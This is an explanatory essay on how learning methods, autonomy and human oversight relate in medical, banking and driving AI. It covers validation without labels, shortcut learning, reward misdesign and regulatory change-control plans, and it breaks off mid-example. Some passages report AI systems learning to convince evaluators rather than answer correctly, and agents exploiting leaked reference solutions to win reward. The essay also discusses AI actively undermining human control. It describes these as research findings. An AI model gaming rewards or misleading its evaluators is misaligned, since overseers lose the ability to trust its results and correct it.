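# Unsupervised learning, autonomous AI and human oversight in medicine, finance and transport

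## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in decisions that hospitals, banks and vehicle operators used to leave to people. Software reads scans, refuses card payments, searches bank accounts for signs of money laundering and drives taxis. A person still makes the final decision in some of these jobs, but in others nobody looks at the individual case unless something goes wrong. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop such a system, whether or not they use that ability in every case.

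AI systems learn with less human instruction than they used to and act with less human approval. Companies deploy them for profit in places where a mistake can kill somebody or empty a bank account. The worry is that people will therefore gradually lose the ability to check, correct or stop these systems, and that the limited autonomy of a taxi or a fraud filter is an early stage of much greater autonomy.

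Parts of this chain are easy to find in published work. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) accept autonomous AI in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but oppose any system that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe the commercial link in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They expect growing economic and strategic incentives to put more capable systems into higher-stakes settings and to give them wider permissions. The last link resembles what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call passive loss of control in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where society relies on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens.

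Each link is a separate claim, though, and the argument depends heavily on the inference marked by the "so" in the middle. The first link is the weakest, partly because it relies on a word with two meanings.

### Four ways of learning

Most current AI is built with machine learning. Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach (2021), in *Autonomy in AI Systems*, credit the term to Arthur Samuel, who used it in 1959 for programs that learn how to solve a problem by analysing data instead of getting the method directly from a programmer. Samuel's programs played checkers. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine which output it gives for each input. Training methods differ in what counts as a good output during training.

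In supervised learning, people supply the answers, called labels, that a model is trained to match. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails that users have marked as spam or not spam, and training changes the filter's parameters until its outputs mostly match those labels. "Supervised" refers only to the use of labels and doesn't require anyone to monitor the filter after training.

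Unsupervised learning means training on data that people haven't labelled. For example, a supermarket can run its loyalty-card records through a program that groups customers with similar shopping baskets. The records don't label any customers as new parents, but an employee later sees that one group buys nappies and works out that they are new parents.

Self-supervised learning also needs no human labels, but it does have targets, which come from the data itself. To train the word suggestions on a phone keyboard, a developer can hide the next word of a sentence, have the model predict it, and compare the prediction with the actual word. The same method works on images, with a hidden patch instead of a hidden word. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from most of their training data this way.

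In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward that people specify. A chess program might get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and over a huge number of games shift toward moves that tend to bring more reward. People don't mark the moves as right or wrong, but they do choose the reward, and it can lead to behavior they didn't want. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that its answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

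People remain involved in all of these methods. They choose the data, the target or the reward, and they decide whether the result is good enough to release. The methods differ in the kind of instruction people give. Labels can also serve as an answer key for testing, so a system without them might be harder to validate, but this doesn't determine who may approve or stop the system's actions. Walsh and colleagues also point out that designers cannot fully document in advance how a learning system will behave. This is a fair reason for caution, but it also applies to systems trained on labelled data, such as a spam filter with a million labels.

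### "Unsupervised" on the road

Outside computer science, "unsupervised" has a different meaning. Tesla sells driver-assistance software called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which a human in the driver's seat supervises. Tesla's web page for the product, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, warns that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". An "unsupervised" car drives with no human watching the road. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, announced unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston for Robotaxi, the company's taxi service.

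In the same investor report, Tesla used both vocabularies together when it wrote that it had upgraded the reinforcement learning stage of training for the newest version of FSD (Supervised). The product is therefore trained partly by a method other than supervised learning, and "supervised" in its name refers to the driver's job of supervising the car. Tesla added that the changes would help it to deploy "unsupervised autonomy" later, meaning driving without that supervision rather than training without labelled data.

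Even within driving, the terms are unclear. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the company now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading. Tesla's latest date for "unsupervised" driving in customers' own cars is the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that owners would get it by adding their cars to the company's managed fleet, and only in the small areas where that fleet already operates.

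"Autonomous" has a similar problem. As Walsh and colleagues explain, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook describes an autonomous agent as one that can learn from its environment beyond what its designer gave it. Autonomy in that sense is a matter of learning, so a reader who also sees driverless cars called autonomous in the newspaper could easily conclude that learning without help and driving without a driver are the same development. The newspaper's sense is more useful for discussing oversight. In that sense, autonomy is how far a system can act without a person approving or carrying out the action. Limited autonomy is autonomy within stated tasks, places or conditions, such as the zone where a driverless taxi may operate.

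### Learning method against autonomy

To check whether unsupervised learning and autonomy go together, the table sorts four typical systems by whether their training relied on human labels and whether they advise a person or act alone.

| | Advises a person | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with labels** | Second reader for mammograms | Automatic refusal of a card payment |
| **Trained mainly without labels** | Anomaly flag for money laundering | Language-model agent |

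An AI second reader for mammograms learns from old breast scans with a known outcome, cancer or no cancer. It gives a new scan a score or marks the image, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back.

An automatic card refusal can rest on the same kind of training. The bank fits a model to years of past payments that customers or investigators identified as fraudulent or genuine, which is among the most conventional forms of machine learning. When the model's fraud score for a new payment crosses a threshold, the bank's system refuses the payment while the customer is still at the till, without an employee approving the decision.

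Money laundering is harder to label, because a bank seldom finds out for certain which customers did it. One workaround is to fit a model to the ordinary movement of money through accounts and flag whatever differs greatly from it. An analyst then reads the file and decides whether to report the customer. The system is trained without labels but has hardly any power to act.

The last cell holds the AI agent, a newer kind of system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as one that can plan toward goals, carry out tasks with several steps, and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". An agent built on a language model might edit files, send messages or place orders. Such an agent does not fit the cell exactly, because developers usually train language models further after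 the self-supervised stage, using human-written examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning.

If the learning method determined how freely a system acts, two of the four cells would be empty. An operator can also move a system from one column to the other without any training. A company can require its agent to ask before every purchase. A bank can send doubtful payments to a clerk instead of refusing them, and a hospital can let its mammogram software clear the easiest scans by itself. In each case, people change only the system's permissions, and its parameters stay the same.

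The two still influence each other. Self-supervised training is a large part of what makes language models broad enough to be useful as agents, so the growth of one has helped the growth of the other. But this means the first link of the chain describes the history of one family of systems rather than a general law, and it doesn't help in judging a card-fraud model.

Walsh and colleagues reach a similar position. They think the type of technique, such as a neural network or decision tree, does little to clarify what people should fear, so they propose asking *where* a system has autonomy. A system has autonomy over data if it can decide when to take in new data, find new sources, or transform data that do not meet the designer's standards. It has autonomy over the model if it can update its own parameters or switch to another type of model. A program that analyses sales from a shop's tills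 receives new data all day but has no autonomy over sources, because it cannot look for data elsewhere. These distinctions are useful, but they mostly concern how the system works internally. A locked model, whose parameters do not change between approved releases, has no autonomy over its parameters but could still refuse ten thousand cards in a morning. An adaptive model, which keeps changing with new data while in use, could have a great deal of that autonomy even if its only task is writing memos.

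### Loops and levels

Engineers and regulators usually describe the human's position in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, makes a decision and acts. With a human in the loop, a person is involved in each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody is watching in time to intervene, although people may have set the rules beforehand and may review the results afterwards.

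Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match these positions to risk, with examples from clinical trials. When software screens patients for eligibility, they want a researcher in the loop to confirm the selections. When it processes reports of non-serious side effects, they would leave a human on the loop to handle the cases the software cannot, such as a report that might be serious after all. They put the monitoring of financial fraud in the same group. They also use the term human in command for ultimate authority over a system and its objectives. Their example is confusing because in it a researcher approves, modifies or rejects the software's predictions, which looks just like being in the loop. The idea is clearer at the level of the institution. A hospital board that can cancel the contract is in command, even if its members never see a scan.

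The difference between case-by-case review and system-level oversight matters more than terms like "human in the loop" suggest. In case-by-case review, a person approves or can veto each decision. System-level oversight applies to the whole system, through testing, sampling, incident reports, permits and shutdowns. A bank that refuses cards automatically has given up case-by-case review but can keep system-level oversight.

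One system can also occupy two positions at once. In the money-laundering example, the analyst is in the loop for every account the software flags, but no human is in the loop for the accounts it passes over, which are nearly all of them. The statement "A person reviews every alert" is therefore true of such a bank but omits most of what the software does.

A 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offers a finer scale. They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can have more or less automation. For decisions and actions they give ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the suggestion within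 a limited time. So if a tired or absent supervisor doesn't respond, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

On this scheme, the mammogram reader is highly automated in analysis but has very little automation in action, while the card refusal is highly automated in all four functions. Giving each a single level of automation would hide these details.

For driving, the standards body SAE International defines six levels of automation. At level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. At level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it helps with both, but the driver must supervise throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the car drives itself within its stated conditions without needing a driver to take over, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. By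 these definitions, FSD (Supervised) is level 2, and a driverless taxi in a mapped zone is level 4.

Even level 5 driving automation falls some way short of what Adewumi and colleagues want to rule out. They use a scale from Bernard Zeigler (1990) on which a system at the first level achieves set objectives, at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and at the third develops its own objectives. They prefer this scale to the six-level driving model because of its third level. A car that could cross a continent unaided would still be going where the passenger told it to go. Their argument against full autonomy may be right, but applying it to driverless taxis requires a further argument that such taxis lead to full autonomy.

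### What would count as loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" was used in other fields before AI researchers adopted it. Stix and colleagues reviewed its uses in several industries and found that in car safety it can mean a skid-like rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. Its meaning varies almost as much in writing on AI, where the main disagreement is over whether control can be regained.

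Bengio, Clare and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, sets a lower bar by defining it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that this wording does not require the loss to be permanent. A US Senate bill sets the bar lower still by including a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the paper gives the awkward example of a chatbot that gets around a guardrail, which it counts as technically a loss-of-control event.

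Loss of control here means a state in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. A definition wide enough to include every malfunction would make the worry true but uninteresting. Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by severity and persistence into three categories. Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and it covers most failures that fall short of the narrow definition, such as a wrongly refused card or a stalled taxi. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. They reserve strict loss of control for human extinction.

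Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that this whole literature defines the loss of control without first defining control. They propose that control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if a system disrupts something they depend on. Control also always belongs to someone, at some level. If a traveller's card stops working abroad, the traveller loses control of the evening but the bank does not lose control of anything. This usefully corrects talk of "humanity" as a single supervisor. But the definition is too broad to test for the loss of control at the end of the chain, because it includes losses that have "existed for a long time".

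The narrow kind of loss of control could be active or passive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues concentrate on the active version, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. This would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the systems the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The passive version doesn't require AI systems to resist human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes it to competitive pressure and strong trust in AI decisions. This is close to the usual account, in which many small handovers add up to a loss of control, but whether they do is an empirical question.

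The Singapore Consensus deals with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and leaves out "narrow systems such as self-driving cars". Bengio, Clare and colleagues also define loss of control only for general-purpose systems. An AI system that reads mammograms can make errors that lead to women's deaths, but it has no means of acting outside its job. Most of the systems in the table are therefore not candidates for active loss of control. They could still contribute to passive loss of control by getting people out of the habit of making decisions.

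People often use the same phrase for three different things: less human involvement, less effective oversight, and irreversible loss of control. When the bank replaces clerks with automatic refusals, human involvement falls at once. But oversight need not fall, and might improve, if the bank logs every refusal, checks a sample each week and can switch back to clerks when the error rate climbs. If it then stops checking the sample, oversight becomes much worse, even though human involvement in individual payments stays at zero. Oversight can also be poor when human involvement is complete on paper, as when a hospital radiologist signs every report but has stopped looking closely at the scans. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, when other evidence shows it is wrong.

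In both places, somebody can still turn the software off. The loss becomes irreversible only if something else disappears too, such as the clerks and radiologists who could do the work by hand, the bank's ability to trade for even a day without the system, or, in the active scenarios, the off switch.

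## Does learning without labels put a system beyond human checking?

A bank that can switch off its fraud filter still needs to know when to do so. Developers usually test a supervised model by holding back some labelled cases during training and counting the model's mistakes on them afterwards. If nobody has labelled any cases, they can't count mistakes this way. This is the best argument that the learning method matters to oversight, and it is partly right.

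### What people still choose

Suppose the bank looks for odd card payments with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input and then tries to rebuild it. Nobody tells the network which payments were fraudulent. But the bank's staff choose which payments it trains on and which facts describe each payment, such as the amount, the hour and the distance from the customer's home. If they leave out the distance, a payment from another continent won't look odd. They also choose the architecture, including how much the network has to compress. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

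$$L(\theta,\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-g_\phi(f_\theta(x_i))\rVert^2$$

N is the number of payments in the training data, and x_i is payment number i, written as a list of numbers. The encoder f turns that list into a shorter one, and the decoder g turns the shorter list back into one of full length. The encoder's parameters are θ, and the decoder's are φ. The double bars and the square mean that the computer subtracts the rebuilt list from the original, squares each difference and adds up the squares. L is the average of this reconstruction error over all the payments.

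The short list can't hold everything, so the network gets good at rebuilding common kinds of payment but stays bad at rare ones. A payment with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) might come back as (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), an error of 0.01. A more unusual payment, (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), might come back as (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), an error of 0.81. The bank uses the error to score how unusual each payment is.

The formula has no term for fraud, so the bank's staff are assuming that fraudulent payments look unusual, and they could be wrong. A thief's grocery purchase near the victim's home would get a low score, and an honest customer's honeymoon spending would get a high one. Staff then set the threshold, often according to how many cases the investigators can handle, and decide whether a score above it leads to a refused payment or just a text message.

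Language models involve a lot of human work at this stage too. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) describes how developers design a model's architecture and how human moderators help to clean the text that companies scrape from the internet, because automatic filters miss subtler problems. An auditor can examine all of these choices, but can't learn from them how often the finished system is wrong.

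### A million payments and no answer key

Suppose the autoencoder scores 1,000,000 payments by how unusual they are, and the bank flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. Investigators check all of them and find that 120 are fraudulent and 880 are genuine. The filter's precision, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent, is therefore 12%. The bank could not calculate an error rate from the scores until the investigators had finished.

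It still doesn't know the filter's recall, the share of all fraud that the filter caught. The investigators' results would be the same whether the filter missed 30 frauds among the other 999,000 payments, and so caught 120 out of 150 (80%), or missed 2,880 and caught only 4%.

To tell the two apart, the bank has to investigate a random sample of the payments that the filter passed. This is expensive because fraud is rare, so the sample must be large. Even with 2,880 missed frauds, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about three, with roughly a 6% chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 would be enough, since it would contain about 29 in the bad case and probably none in the good one, but it would require ten times as many investigations as the flagged payments did.

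Customers do some of this labelling for free when they report payments they didn't make. Money launderers don't report their own transactions, so a bank will find it much harder to estimate recall for money laundering. In both cases, people have to supply the missing labels, and the bank decides how many to pay for.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A good score can be misleading even when there is an answer key. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same fault in models trained without task labels in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025.

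Their medical case starts with PubMedCLIP, a model that learned by matching medical images to their captions. The researchers used labels to train a small classifier on top of it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 88.6%, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. The X-rays came from two collections. One, from the US National Institutes of Health, contained only negative cases, and the classifier got all of those right. The other was a mixed collection on the website GitHub, which is closer to what a hospital would see. On that collection, accuracy dropped to 75.2%, and the classifier gave a positive result for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The 40% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 25 test images, but a hospital could hardly use a classifier with an error rate anywhere near it.

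To find the cause, the researchers traced the similarity the model computed between pairs of images back to the parts of the images responsible. PubMedCLIP represented COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because they had writing on them.

In the industrial case, a detector compares photos of products with photos of flawless ones and gives a high score to anything too different. It missed 4% of defects at first, but 26% after the researchers switched to better software for shrinking the photos, which smooths away fine-grained noise. The detector was unchanged and the images had improved, but its scores had depended partly on the noise, so defective products looked more normal without it.

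The distance formula, which people chose, strongly affected how much the change of software lowered performance. The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.80 with squared differences, from 0.93 to 0.74 with absolute differences, and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers. Once the researchers understood the problem, they put a blur in front of the squared version, and it scored 0.93 with the new software.

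Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning algorithms more than the data. Two of their other models had learned by matching different crops of the same photo. In a photo of a person with a fish, the person is often enough to match the crops, so training does little to make the network represent the fish. When the researchers tested one of these models only on fish photos with people in them, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. The accuracy of a network with the same architecture but trained on labels fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%. This is evidence that labels can help, although the model trained without labels lost no accuracy in a similar test with logos on trucks.

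### Which hospital did this tissue come from?

Pathology models have the same weakness. Every laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue slightly differently, and self-supervised training picks up any regular difference, whether or not it is related to disease. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and found the problem in every one. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, a slide's hospital could be predicted from the models' internal features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a system labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the system associated with healthy tissue. Corrections after training reduced such errors but didn't eliminate them.

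In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) measured how often a model's internal representation of a tissue image depends more on the hospital it came from than on whether it shows a tumour. An image passes their test if its nearest neighbours of the same tissue type (tumour or normal) from another hospital are closer in that representation than its nearest neighbours of the other type from the same hospital. On their main benchmark of 20,400 images, 9% failed with the best of 20 models and 99% with the worst. Nearly all the models could still tell tumour from normal tissue very well, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little difference between them.

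The check itself needs labels for both tissue type and hospital. It can't find a distortion that nobody has thought to label, such as a faulty batch of stain that two hospitals shared. This limitation is more serious than the cost of labelling, because spending more on labels doesn't help if nobody knows what to look for.

### When people write the reward

In reinforcement learning, people do define what counts as success, but they may define it badly. Suppose engineers give a simulated car 1 point for every 10 metres it travels toward its destination and take away 10 points for a crash. A completed one-kilometre trip earns 100 points. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 points, which is more than the 0 points it would earn by staying parked.

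Researchers have published rewards with this flaw. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues were able to compare crashing halfway with staying parked for the rewards in nine papers, and crashing scored higher in seven. Raising the penalty only partly fixes this. If the crash penalty in the example is 150 points, crashing halfway scores −100, but a car that crashes on every second trip still averages 0, the same as a parked car. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even crash rate for all nine papers. None of the rewards required a lower crash rate than their rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine was for a racing game, and all are at least five years old, so this isn't evidence about the taxis now on the road.

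Anyone with the reward could have found these flaws by simple arithmetic before training began, which is an advantage over the autoencoder's formula. Omissions are harder to spot. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that a reward for short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. Zhao also warns against expressing an absolute clinical prohibition only as a large penalty, because the system may incur the penalty if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

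Loopholes can also lie outside the reward formula. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes how language-model agents were trained on software tasks where the developers had accidentally left reference solutions within reach. In one early run, 43% of the rewarded attempts in one training environment had exploited these solutions. The developers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files. Reinforcement learning may make this kind of behavior more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one pair of models on one set of tasks.

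### How much is due to the missing labels?

Supervised networks fail in similar ways. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays, so a network can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier test of a supervised network that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. In the new study, MedCLIP, a model that had learned from X-rays and medical reports, scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without when a small labelled classifier was added on top. The two tests differ too much to show that MedCLIP is the safer design, and they give no evidence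 that labels prevent shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues also found MedCLIP overconfident, meaning that its stated probabilities of disease were too high.

Human answer keys also contain mistakes. In one public collection, Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. When they looked at five images that software had marked as having no drain, three showed a drain.

No one can read a supervised network's reasons off its parameters either. Researchers have to use the same kinds of tools on supervised and unsupervised networks, and these tools can help look for a shortcut without labels for it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes one such search in RAD-DINO, a medical image model. The researchers split its internal activity into 12,288 features, kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from the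 rest, and had a language model judge which were probably irrelevant to the disease. The language model saw no labels for drains, but the researchers used labels for the disease to pick the 120 features.

Most of the systems in this section combine methods. The COVID-19 detector had a base trained without labels and a top layer trained with them, as do many pathology systems. Even when training uses no labels, a hospital can pay experts to label a few hundred cases for a test, so "beyond human checking" is too strong. The missing labels affect when people learn the error rate and how much it costs to learn it. Developers can put a model into use without first producing a set of correct answers to test it against, and if nobody pays for one later, the error rate stays unknown.

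A flaw in a base model trained without labels can also pass into every product that other companies build on it. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing the base model itself, since otherwise each company has to find and fix the same fault separately. Sharing a base model therefore makes oversight harder, but a shared supervised model could spread its faults in the same way.

Training a system on labels doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep checking it. A hospital might test a supervised scan reader only once, before buying it, on another hospital's patients. A bank that investigates 10,000 random payments its autoencoder let through knows more about how well its system works than that hospital does.

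## Do systems go on changing themselves after they are deployed?

The bank used its 10,000 investigations to estimate the error rate of the filter that scored those payments. If the bank replaces the filter a month later, or the filter changes by itself, that error rate may no longer apply. So how long a check stays useful depends on how a system changes after deployment and on who can stop a change.

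### Locked, adaptive and the usual case in between

A locked model does not learn from the scans it processes after deployment, but an adaptive model may change within days.

Most deployed systems seem to use a locked model and send data back to the maker, which retrains a copy, tests it and releases it as a new version. Over a year this can change a system as much as adaptive learning would, but people get a chance to refuse each version.

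A driverless taxi company, for example, might have its cars upload difficult moments, such as hard braking or a request for remote help. If engineers notice that the cars hesitate at fire hoses lying across the road, they collect similar cases and retrain a copy of the driving software while the cars keep running the old version. They then test the copy on recorded and simulated drives, including situations the old version already handled, because fixing one fault can bring back another. A manager can refuse to release the copy if it does worse. If it does well, the company might install it in twenty cars with safety drivers before sending it to a thousand. The manager can still stop the release during this trial or restore the old version later.

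In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the new version does not need federal approval before release. The federal road-safety regulator can demand a recall afterwards, and a state can suspend the company's permit.

A fraud model goes through a similar cycle, except that the labels arrive late. Customers may take weeks to notice a stolen card, so the bank's data scientists can't immediately assume that an unreported payment was genuine. After retraining the model, they test it on recent payments it hasn't seen, and may run it silently beside the old model to compare which payments each would refuse. Validation staff, who ideally had no part in building the model, can reject it. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on such checks with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most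 to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Nearly all the people who can refuse a release in these two examples work for the company that wants to release it.

### Approving changes in advance

Medicine relies more on outside approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a medical device maker to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every quarter might have to apply four times a year.

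A predetermined change control plan lets the company ask once. The FDA reviews the planned changes together with the device, and the company can then make them without a new application. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA explained what it expects for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

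- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states how often updates will come, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether all devices will get the same update or each hospital its own.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests deal with the risks.

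The FDA recommends keeping the list of changes short and specific. Its hypothetical examples give a fair idea of the limits:

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on new phones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A version for patients, or one that uses heat-sensing cameras |
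| Ventilator-settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Better detection and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

Suppose the original alarm catches 90% of patients who become unstable, and the plan's pass mark allows this to fall by at most 2 percentage points in return for fewer false alarms. The company can release a retrained version that catches 89%, but not one that catches 87%. If the new version can also predict instability in advance, the company can't sell it for that purpose, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

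In the ventilator example, the FDA had approved the change, but the company couldn't carry out the test it had promised and used another. That alone would require a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but breaking an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

On the other hand, the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan. The company only has to summarise them when it next applies for something else. The FDA therefore relies on the quality of the tests it approved at the start.

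*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring, retrained a locked model under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original on sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identified) and specificity (the share without it that it cleared). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

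Predetermined change control plans are still uncommon. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, and 10% of the plans had no reported list of modifications. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies probably counted different sets of devices, since 168 is well below a third of the three-year total. By either count, the makers of most devices have no advance permission to make significant changes to them.

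The EU's AI Act similarly provides for a new assessment after any "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, except for changes the provider defined during the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, so a vague one might let a provider make many changes without a new assessment.

### When a supplier replaces the model

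A product built on a large language model can change without its maker doing anything. The maker often rents the model from another company, which updates it on its own schedule. In a briefing for its advisory committee, the FDA noted that such products may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often".

Regulators haven't settled how to treat this. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative devices, which changes no policy, the FDA asks how makers should detect a supplier's update. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options it raises range from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorisation before the change. For now, a significant change needs a new application unless a plan covers it, but makers will find that rule hard to follow if they don't know that anything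 has changed.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on the problem in February 2026, using a tool that summarises patient records for the National Health Service. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants thought that a plan could often cover small changes to the instructions given to the model, but that switching to another version of the underlying model would usually fall outside a plan. These views are not policy, and UK law doesn't yet formally provide for such plans.

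Language models are also hard to test after a switch. They can give different answers to the same question, so the maker can't just check that the new version's answers match the old ones. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the consultancy's own proposal to rerun a fixed test every night, so that an unannounced change shows up quickly. It also advises makers to negotiate contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes. Innolitics sells this kind of help, but the advice is sensible. Still, a nightly test can miss even a doubling of the error rate. On 200 cases, a rise from 1% to 2% means about four errors instead of two, which could easily be chance.

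A maker can also limit what the language model is allowed to do. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product for managing type 2 diabetes medication, together with a change control plan. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company calls it the first cleared device in which patients deal directly with a language model. The software carries out a treatment plan that a clinician has specified, and Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. With that design, a replacement model might record a blood-sugar reading wrongly, but it shouldn't be able to invent a dosing rule.

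Banks have even less guidance to follow, because the new US model-risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" in a passage quoted by American Banker.

### Getting worse without changing

A locked model can still become less accurate as the world around it changes. This loss of accuracy, called drift, may be gradual or sudden, and it occurs when the data the model receives, or the meaning of those data, no longer match what it learned from. Drift can occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, thieves move from stolen cards to fake invoices, or a city fills up with electric scooters.

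A locked system's alerts can become less reliable simply because the condition it predicts becomes less common. Suppose an alert catches 80% of patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, it gives 80 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so 64% of its alerts are right. On a healthier ward where only 20 of 1,000 deteriorate, it gives 16 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so about 25% are right. Nurses on the second ward could reasonably stop trusting the alert, even though its parameters have not changed.

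Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, so banning all changes would not be safe either. But retraining depends on the new records being reliable, and the model itself may have distorted them.

### How a useful alert can erase its own evidence

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's model flags 100 patients as high-risk, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alert prompts doctors to treat all 100, and only 15 deteriorate, so the model has prevented 15 bad outcomes.

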